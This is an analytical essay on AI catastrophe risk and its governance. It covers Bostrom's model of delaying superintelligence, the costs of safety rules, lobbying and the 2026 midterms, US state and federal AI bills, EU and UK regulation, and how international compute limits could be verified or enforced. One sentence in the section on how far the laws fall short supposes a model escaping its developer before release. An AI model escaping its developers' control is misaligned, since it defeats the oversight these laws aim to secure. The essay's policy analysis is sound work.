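
| Initial risk | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3% discount rate, and life with AI twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years |

Discounting lengthens the first set of delays because the extra centuries of life lie mostly in the distant future. A better life after the launch shortens them again. If safety work achieves nothing, the best choice in the model at a 50% risk and a 3% discount rate is never to launch, unless life would be twice as good afterwards, in which case it is to launch at once.

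Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once developers have the finished system to study, so he prefers a short pause at that point. He also finds that tests are useful because people can launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones, but this only works if whoever is in charge acts on the results. If ordinary medicine were about to slow ageing by 90%, people would lose less by waiting 50 years for safer AI than they would now by waiting ten.

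The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Another critic feared that people would quote the calculation in favour of acceleration even though it assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim that counting only existing people is the correct view. He thinks it could be one part of a more complex view, and that it is worth knowing what it implies.

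That is a fair defence of the exercise, but the omission matters a great deal for policy. If humanity went extinct, no later generations would be born. A ten-year delay would be terrible for those who died during it, but later generations could still have the long lives Bostrom describes. His results also depend on superintelligence being able to stop ageing, and doing so soon enough to save people who are already old.

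### What light rules would cost

Testing and reporting rules leave most of the benefits of AI in place, so their downside depends mainly on how much they slow companies down. Supporters of such rules in the United States have put the direct cost of safety tests at 0.1–0.2% of the cost of training a model. People at AI companies said that most of the burden would come from complexity, extra staff and delay, and suggested a total about ten times as high, or 1–2% of the training cost.

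Opponents reply that a company can't keep this work separate from everything else it does. Researchers have to coordinate with evaluators and wait for results, so they try fewer ideas, and talented engineers may prefer an employer with less paperwork. Opponents argue that this slows the whole company and could cost it much more than 2%. Supporters answer that they multiplied their estimate by ten to allow for these effects. Some people who know the field add that testing a model resembles ordinary research, which staff generally like doing, and that leading companies already do most of what the rules would require. If so, the rules would add little cost, but they would improve safety mainly at companies that do less.

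All these estimates are informal, but even the higher ones look small compared with the monetary cost of a catastrophe. If a model costs $1 billion to train, 1% of that is $10 million. Suppose a catastrophe killed nobody but destroyed a year of the world's output, very roughly $100 trillion. Spending $10 million would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of that catastrophe by one in ten million.

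Delay matters more, at least on Bostrom's assumptions. If superintelligence is ten years away, a rule that slows development by 1% postpones its arrival by about five weeks, during which an average person has a 0.25% chance of dying. A rule that slows development by 10% postpones it by a year, which raises that chance to 2.5%. If the risk of catastrophe is 5%, the first rule has to remove about a twentieth of the risk to be worthwhile, and the second has to remove about half. A testing rule might plausibly remove a twentieth, but it is much less likely to remove half. So if superintelligence would bring the benefits Bostrom expects, it matters a lot whether the opponents are right about how much regulation slows development.

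Opponents also doubt that the tests governments ask for would prevent the disasters that supporters fear. This objection is about r, not cost. Even a very cheap rule fails the adoption test if the required tests can't detect the dangerous behaviour or nobody acts on the results.

### What it costs to go first

Adopting a rule alone can cost more than adopting it together with competitors. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that ten companies compete, and that a safety test costs each of them $10 million and delays its next model by a month. If all ten run the test, they spend $100 million in total and none falls behind the others. If only one runs it, that company spends $10 million and also loses a month of sales to its rivals, worth perhaps $200 million, so its total cost is more than twice what all ten would have spent together.

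For a single company or country, the adoption test becomes

p × r₁ × L₁ > c + g

For a company or country acting alone, r₁ is the share of the risk that its restraint removes, L₁ is the part of the loss that falls on it, c is the cost of complying, and g is the advantage it gives its rivals, as in the example of countries A and B. Compared with a rule for everyone, r₁ is smaller because the others carry on, L₁ is smaller because most of the victims are other people, and g is added to c. The benefits of a rule could therefore far exceed its costs for the world as a whole, even if no single company would benefit from adopting it alone.

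Jones thinks that without government intervention the outcome is almost certainly inefficient, meaning that a different arrangement could leave some people better off and nobody worse off. He told Gilson that the companies' reasoning is a prisoner's dilemma. Each one thinks that slowing down would change nothing, and that it should stay in the race because it may be safer than the others. Jones raises the possibility of taxing the chips used for AI and spending the money on safety research. Such a tax would fall on every company, so none would lose ground to a competitor in the same country.

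The people who decide may also accept more risk than the public would. Growiec and Prettner suspect that the political leaders and company heads likely to decide have an unusually low aversion to existential risk. They note that several heads of AI companies have put the risk at about 10–25% and kept building AI. In their main example, a planner with θ = 1 would also go ahead at 25%, while one with θ = 1.5 would refuse even at 0.3%.

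*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a forum post, finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept a higher risk. It also concludes that sharing safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. For example, if a technique cuts the risk from a launch from 30% to 15%, somebody who would have held back at 30% may go ahead.

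Even a rule that binds everybody burdens some people much more than others. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from an early launch. By his rule for waiting, somebody with five years to live, who has about a 20% chance of dying during a one-year pause, would want the pause to make AI much safer, while somebody with 60 years to live, whose chance is under 2%, could accept it for a small improvement. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as some theories of social welfare do, therefore favours shorter delays.

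Countries that are behind in AI would lose little from testing rules, since they have few companies to test. They could lose more from a pause, because the leading countries could keep using the systems they already had, while the others waited longer for cheap medical advice or teaching and had no chance to catch up. But a catastrophe would kill their citizens too, and they have little influence over the companies that might cause one.

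A pause would hurt investors first. They have paid for data centres expecting better models, so their shares would fall on the day a government announced the pause. Investors can estimate their losses and pay lobbyists accordingly, whereas the people a rule saves will never know that it saved them.

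## Whether national politics can pass the needed laws

The advantage that investors have over the people a rule would save is an example of a general problem, which the economist Mancur Olson described in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A safety law protects everyone, including people who did nothing to get it passed, so one person has reason to pay for a campaign only if

F × V > C

where V is what the campaign can be expected to bring the whole group, F is the fraction that goes to that person, and C is the campaign's cost.

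Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule would be worth $100 each to 250 million citizens and would cost five companies $2 billion each. Its total benefits would be $25 billion and its total costs $10 billion. Suppose also that a $50 million campaign on either side would shift the chance of the rule passing by ten percentage points. A company that paid for a campaign against the rule could expect to save $200 million, while a citizen who paid for one in favour could expect to gain only $10. If all 250 million citizens shared the cost, each would pay 20 cents for that expected $10, but no single person's 20 cents would make a noticeable difference to whether the rule passed.

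The citizens are free-riding on each other, which is a coordination failure. The citizens and the companies, however, have a conflict of interest, because each company would lose $2 billion. Olson allowed that a group can still get what it wants if one member cares enough to pay for it alone.

Other features of politics help the opponents. Voters choose candidates rather than individual policies, so someone who wants AI rules but cares more about petrol prices may vote for a candidate who opposes them. A bill also has to survive several veto points, the stages at which somebody can stop it. If it has a 70% chance of passing each of five independent stages, it has about a 17% chance of becoming law. Politicians' short terms and the fear that companies will relocate also make AI rules harder to pass.

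A scandal can make an obscure issue matter to the public for a few weeks. Companies that face many different state laws may prefer one national law, even a fairly strict one. A law in a large market can also spread, because other legislatures copy it and companies find it easier to follow one set of rules everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the European version of this the Brussels effect.

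### What Americans want and what they vote on

Most Americans say AI is developing too fast. In an AP-NORC poll of October 2026, 64% of adults said its pace was "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports that almost the same share, 63%, thought so in February. Pew also let people answer "not sure", which 16% did, and 19% said the pace was about right.

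The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether the government "has done (too little), (too much), or about the right amount" to regulate AI. In June and July, 68% said too little and 8% said too much. Even among Republicans, 58% said too little.

These questions leave out the downsides of regulation, which makes it easy to ask for more. In a Fox News poll that did include one, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Still, nobody asked them about a particular law. Somebody who thinks the government has done too little may have jobs or children's chatbots in mind. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 people said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, but nearly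 as many said the same about protecting workers.

Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people in early spring and in summer. The share who wanted more regulation rose by 2.5 points, but this could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.1 to +7.2 points. The share who opposed new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61%.

Data centres then became an election issue. In a November NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called them "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. They add that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy mattered more. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes what appears to be the same 56% as voters influenced by "AI and data centers",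 so the figure doesn't show how many had AI itself in mind.

An August survey of 1,000 adults helps to separate opposition to data centres from distrust of AI. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, written for Talking Points Memo by the researchers who ran the survey, reports that 65% opposed data centres in their communities. When asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or its industry. Opponents of data centres were more likely to say they would vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This is a correlation with how people said they would vote, and some may have adopted their party's view of data centres.

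According to the same article, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres, including an outright ban on building them in Ohio. Ballot measures avoid most veto points because they go straight to voters, and these also succeeded because the harm was local and visible. But a company that can't build in Ohio can build in another state, and a developer can train a dangerous model in either state.

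### What the states enacted

California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut their models down and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly grave harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several of California's members of Congress opposed the bill. Newsom objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them for something risky.

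A year later he signed SB 53, also by state senator Scott Wiener. It covers models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and puts the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers. SB 53 does not ban releasing an unreasonably risky model, and legislators dropped an audit requirement before passing it. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

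Two more California bills, introduced in 2025, addressed the lack of auditors. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and originally offered certified developers some protection against lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and standards for their conduct.

New York also weakened its RAISE Act before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the text closer to California's. The final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois went further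 than either state with SB 315, which requires audits.

California's rules have spread, as the theory about large markets predicts. Utah's HB 286 used the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, and a federal draft of June 2026 used California's definition of a catastrophe. But these rules came from the weaker law, in which California settled for disclosure, and New York's governor could then ask for the same terms.

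### Attempts to override the states

The technology industry has argued for preemption, meaning that one national rule would replace state AI laws. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the association assumed. The association also counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law.

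A company that wants one uniform rule may not want a strict one. In the summer of 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, with no federal standard to replace state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal.

The White House then tried to override state AI laws without Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override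 state AI laws.

Legal pressure can change a law before a court rules. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any ruling, the state replaced it with a law based on giving notice. According to a privacy group, the new version removed many safety and testing requirements.

Utah's HB 286, which would have made large AI developers publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, failed because the White House opposed it. The bill had passed a state House committee with no votes against. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate. The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, still won his Republican primary in June, defeating a sitting state senator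 with 69.5% of the vote.

### Money and the midterm elections

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI regulation in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules. Its donors included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wanted stricter regulation and received money from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million.

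Olson's argument implies that the industry would far outspend the safety side. The safety side kept up because a few rich people were willing to pay for something that would benefit everyone, which is the exception he allowed. Amodei may also have commercial reasons to prefer rules that his competitors find harder to meet. Spending by these two groups is only part of the industry's political money. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans.

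The networks' largest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him in the June primary, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. His defeat was a warning to state legislators considering similar bills, though it was also evidence that the side with more money can lose.

The victory hurt Leading the Future in other ways. After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how the AI groups changed tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash. According to Sledge's figures, repeated in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections.

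Forty-one of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future won seats in Congress, as did ten of the 17 backed by Public First. These results are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. The candidates it backed also did not always agree with its donors. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI regulations that the donors opposed. Two of Public First's winners, Wiener and Colorado's Manny Rutinel, wrote major state AI laws and will now sit in the House.

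The elections gave Democrats both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and, if every member votes, 290 representatives, so Democrats would need eleven Republicans in the Senate and about thirty in the House. After the election, a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed to the 60-vote requirement. His side only needs to block a law, which takes fewer allies than passing one.

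### What Congress might pass

The most serious federal proposal began in June 2026 as a 269-page draft by a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan. It covered AI models that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or act harmfully without meaningful human oversight. The draft defined a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

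According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. In return, the draft would have barred states from regulating how companies build models. Both the audits and the limits on states would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

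The draft was split into 11 bills because it involved the work of as many as eight House committees. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the House Science Committee approved its share in July, but that none had reached a full House vote by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". The safety rules went to a different committee as the FRONTIER Act.

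Unlike any state law described here, this bill would let the Secretary of Commerce order a company to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand, so that the federal rules would be a minimum. Lau and colleagues cite a report that she also wants disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte. That would please safety advocates but could lose her the Republican votes she needs in the Senate.

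Other proposals are stricter. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress creates an agency to protect the public. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents, though by then it might be too late.

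Congress moves faster under pressure from voters or the press. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a permitting bill that also protects households from the energy costs of data centres. On 29 October *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials considered an executive close to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Within three weeks the Commerce Department had issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips abroad, and leaders of both parties in the House had backed adding chip controls to the annual defence bill. A scandal can therefore produce rules quickly, but this one was about China, and the resulting rules restrict a rival more than they restrict American developers.

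In the meantime, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It might still help if the companies are in a trust game and can see whether the others keep their word, but not if they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

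### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further than any American law. Since August 2025 it has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most powerful models must test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group.

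The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, so a company with $20 billion in revenue could owe $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

Europe has few companies that build such models, so most of the cost falls on foreign firms whose employees don't vote there. But European developers, including France's Mistral, lobbied against binding rules for these models, and in late 2023 the French, German and Italian governments tried to replace the rules with self-regulation.

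Since then the EU has delayed other parts of the law. The Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The delay suggests that Europe is less willing to burden its own businesses, but the Commission keeps its powers over general-purpose models.

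Britain shows that a government can fail to act even when hardly anyone could stop it. The Labour Party promised in 2024 to impose binding rules on the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, and won a large majority in a parliament where the governing party can usually pass what it wants. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 still listed no bill on frontier AI (the most capable models). A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one. Competition for American investment is a better explanation for the delay than veto points, since a government with such a majority faces few of them.

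### How far the laws fall short

To prevent a catastrophe, somebody has to notice that a model is dangerous and have the power to stop it. The laws described here mostly help with noticing:

| What a law would need to do | Examples already enacted | Proposed in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Make companies explain how they manage severe risks | California, the EU, New York from January 2027 | FRONTIER Act |
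| Have someone outside the company check | Illinois, the EU | FRONTIER Act |
| Let the government stop a release | The EU, within its own market | FRONTIER Act, superintelligence ban |
| Let the government stop development or internal use | None | FRONTIER Act, superintelligence ban |

The last row matters most for loss of control, because a model could escape its developer before anyone sells it. The EU can keep a model off its market, but it can't stop an American company from training it in Texas. The laws in force therefore probably remove a small share of the risk (r in the previous section's adoption test). Disclosure could increase that share by giving legislators evidence for stronger rules.

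Coordination failure, such as free-riding among voters, explains only part of this gap. The data-centre votes show that voters can overcome free-riding when the harm is local. Another part is that the companies that spent money against regulation had interests that conflicted with the public's, although the split between the donors to the two networks shows that interests differ within the industry.

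The White House's opposition to HB 286 is hard to explain solely by President Trump's argument that slowing down would help China. Publishing a safety plan and reporting accidents would hardly have slowed American companies, and the largest already had to do much the same in California. The White House may have objected to the duties themselves or to any state making its own rules. An agreement with China would not resolve either objection, because they concern what the law should be and who should make it.

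The China argument is stronger against a power to halt development. A president who believed a halt was necessary and had the votes for it might still refuse to order one unless China stopped too.

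## Whether rival states can make an agreement and keep it

No court or police force could make the United States or China keep a promise to halt AI development, so a treaty between them would last only as long as each preferred staying in to leaving. The economist Scott Barrett modeled treaties of this kind in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and found that they cannot hold many countries when full cooperation would benefit those countries much more than acting separately.

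A simple version of his model has ten identical countries. Each unit of restraint by any country is worth 1 to every country, and a country that supplies x units bears a cost of x²/2. A country acting alone considers only its own benefit and stops at one unit. Treaty members do what is best for the members as a group, so in a treaty of k countries each supplies k units. This gives the following payoffs:

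| Treaty members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 | – |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

A member of the ten-country treaty would gain by leaving because its costs would fall from 50 to 0.5, while the other nine would each cut their restraint only from ten units to nine. Countries keep leaving until three remain, at which point no member gains by leaving. The three-member treaty achieves about 12% of what full cooperation would. With a hundred countries, full cooperation would achieve far more, but the treaty still has three members and achieves about 0.1% of that gain. In Barrett's fuller versions of the model, a treaty can be large only if it achieves little more than countries would have achieved without it.

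Very few countries could build the most dangerous AI, which makes the problem easier. If only two countries matter, their treaty holds in this model, because a country that leaves knows the other will go back to acting alone. But the model assumes the other country notices the departure at once, and it leaves out the advantage a defector gains over its rival.

### Clauses, penalties and payments

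Under a minimum-participation clause, a treaty takes effect only once enough countries have joined. If the treaty in the example required all ten countries, a country that refused would get 9.5 instead of 50, so all ten would join. But the threat to abandon the treaty is hard to believe, because if one country refused, the other nine could still get 41.5 each by going ahead without it.

The threat is easier to believe for AI, since neither the United States nor China would want to stop alone. The clause could count computing power instead of countries. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in known AI clusters and China 15%. These figures are more than a year old and cover only a fraction of the world's clusters. If they are roughly right, a treaty that took effect only when its members held more than 85% of AI computing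 power would need both countries to join.

A trade penalty makes it more expensive to stay out or leave. In the ten-country treaty, the penalty for leaving would have to be more than 31.5. For AI, the obvious penalty is to cut off the supply of chips, because so few companies make them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all the fast memory they need. A few governments acting together could therefore keep most countries from building a large AI project.

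China is harder to threaten because it already faces this penalty. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the best chip China can buy under licence. He said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own, though he thought they were many years behind. The United States would instead have to offer to relax its controls in return for restraint, and China would keep any chips it had bought if the agreement collapsed.

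Side payments can compensate countries that would otherwise lose from a treaty, as China might from a freeze that left it in second place. The leading country could offer China access to its models over the internet, which, unlike chips, it could later withdraw. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, finds that states could already verify agreements to share resources, provided the giver can tolerate the risk of misuse. Agreements to pool resources for a common project face fewer political problems.

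### What inspectors would have to count

An agreement could limit the number of AI chips a country owns, the data centres that house them, the size of training runs, or how people run finished models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), separates computing that a state declares from computing it hides. For declared computing, inspectors must confirm that the state built and ran its models as it claims and that the test results are genuine. For hidden computing, they must confirm that known data centres are not doing secret work and that no hidden data centres exist. A state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever of these checks is weakest.

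Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. The main methods are at very different stages:

| Method | Readiness | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | In use | What a data centre is computing, and small or disguised sites |
| Chip makers' sales records | Ready if governments demand them | Smuggled chips |
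| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Ready | Small, loyal teams |
| Security features in existing chips | In commercial use | Cheating by a state with excellent hackers |
| Devices that record traffic between chips | Months to a few years away | Unknown until experts try to defeat them |
| Power meters and other sensors on chips | Need development | Violations within the margin of error |
| New monitoring features built into chips | Several years away | Older chips, and flaws that a manufacturer hid |

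Researchers already use satellites to track data centre construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* cites an Epoch AI project that combines satellite images with building permits. But finding a data centre doesn't reveal what it is used for. The traffic-recording devices are meant to provide that information. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes one that copies the signals in a data centre's optical cables, and its designers think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

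### How much could stay hidden

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips made so far can be traced to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which leaves roughly a million unaccounted for. Inspectors couldn't completely rule out a hidden site with the computing power of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022, although hiding one would be difficult.

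At typical efficiency, 10,000 H100s running for three months perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. A hidden site of that size could therefore train a model above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but below California's threshold of 10^26. A site ten times as large could train a model above both.

Better algorithms make these hidden sites more dangerous every year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, after two years 10,000 hidden chips could do what had taken 80,000. A treaty that limited training runs to 10^26 operations would have to lower its limit to about 1.6 × 10^24 after four years to keep preventing the training of equally capable models. About 500 H100s could perform that many operations in three months, but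 the methods Baker and colleagues describe are designed to detect the use of thousands of chips.

A treaty could slow this erosion by also restricting research on algorithms. But a few people with a modest number of chips can do such research, so it is much harder to detect than a data centre. Running a finished model can also take far fewer chips than training it, so someone who steals a dangerous model or keeps a secret copy could run it despite limits on training.

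A state could also spread a training run across many small sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, argues in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that a secret network would need tens of thousands of nodes, and that technicians would have to visit each one. Somebody involved would probably report the operation. If each of 200 people independently had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one report would be 87%, compared with 18% for 20 people.

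### Checking a computation without seeing it

States don't want inspectors to copy their models or read military secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a way around this that relies on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string of characters computed from a piece of data. It doesn't reveal the data, but anyone who later receives the data can use the string to check that the data hasn't changed.

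Suppose China trains a model. Equipment that both countries have inspected records cryptographic commitments to the code, the training data and the finished model. China later sends the originals to a neutral data centre that both countries guard. A computer there checks that they match the commitments, then runs American tests on the model. The Americans learn only whether the model passed, and China doesn't see the tests, so it can't train the model to pass them.

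Parts of this already work, though nobody has yet built the neutral data centre. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a pilot in which the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran code they had all inspected on private data from more than one of them. The pilot used confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that keeps data secret while a chip processes it. Harack thinks this is good enough for commercial models, but he would not count on it to withstand a determined effort by the United States or China.

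Even good equipment will raise false alarms. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online essay, points out that random checks only have to catch a cheating state once. If a state cheats in 1% of its computations, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. But if an honest computation fails a check one time in a thousand, 300 checks on an honest state have about a 26% chance of raising at least one false alarm. A state caught cheating could therefore blame a malfunction, and a suspicious government could accuse an honest rival.

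### Whether imperfect checks are good enough

Sceptics argue that a pact to slow AI down can't yet be verified. States will reject monitoring that exposes their secrets, and the technology for monitoring without exposing them isn't ready for an opponent with a government's resources, which could steal the secret keys inside chips or fake the records of what the chips had computed. On this view, a slowdown has to wait for years of research, and the AI it was meant to stop may be built before then.

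AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that human inspectors could check whether the United States and China were keeping an agreement. Each country's inspectors would work inside the other's leading AI companies, where they could question staff and read messages, code and records of computer use, most of which the companies already keep. The essay notes that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. It also argues that AI companies can't keep their secrets from foreign spies anyway.

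The comparison with warheads is limited because inspectors counted warheads under covers without learning how they worked, whereas AI inspectors would read the research their hosts wanted to protect. A government that fears some theft may still refuse to hand over all of its research. The essay's proposal does show that the remaining obstacle is largely political, at least for known companies. For secret military projects, inspectors would still depend on counting chips.

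Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that an agreement needs no trust if cheating is likely enough to be discovered and costly enough to be a bad bet. The earlier example of countries A and B gives an idea of how likely that is. Mutual restraint was worth 5 to each. A country that cheated unnoticed got 3 + g, where g is the advantage it gained over its rival. If the rival finds out in time and stops restraining itself, both get 0. With a chance d of discovery, honesty pays when

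d > 1 − 5/(3 + g)

A 29% chance of discovery is enough when g = 4, but the chance has to be 78% when g = 20 and 95% when g = 100. People who think the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world therefore need almost perfect verification, while people who expect a smaller prize can accept much less. Discovery also has to come early enough for the rival to catch up.

### Deterrence instead of trust

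Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states prevent each other from racing by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would disrupt the project, first with covert interference, then with open cyberattacks, and finally with strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe the great powers could already carry out such sabotage. They advise states to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

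The main criticism is that nobody knows when to strike. AI improves gradually, and a dangerous project may look from outside like any other data centre, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. A state could start a needless war by attacking too early, or wait until it can no longer stop its rival. Sabotage also leaves the researchers and their ideas intact, so it may only delay the project. And a state that expects an attack has good reason to hide and disperse its computers, which makes verification harder.

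Threats would work better as the penalty in a treaty, because a treaty could specify what counts as a violation. Wagman suggests agreeing on warning signs in advance, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does itself. If those signs appeared, certain kinds of work would slow or stop before anyone built a dangerous system.

### Earlier agreements

| | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear treaties (from 1987) |
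|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost of complying** | Low, because industry found substitutes | Low for the United States, which had already given up these weapons | Moderate, because each side kept enough weapons to deter the other |
| **Verification** | National reports, backed by measurements of the air | None | Inspections, satellites and exchanges of data |
| **Penalty** | Trade restrictions and loss of aid | Complaint to the UN Security Council | The other side stops complying |
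| **Result** | Countries phased out nearly all the chemicals | A huge secret Soviet programme | Deep cuts, but the treaties eventually lapsed |

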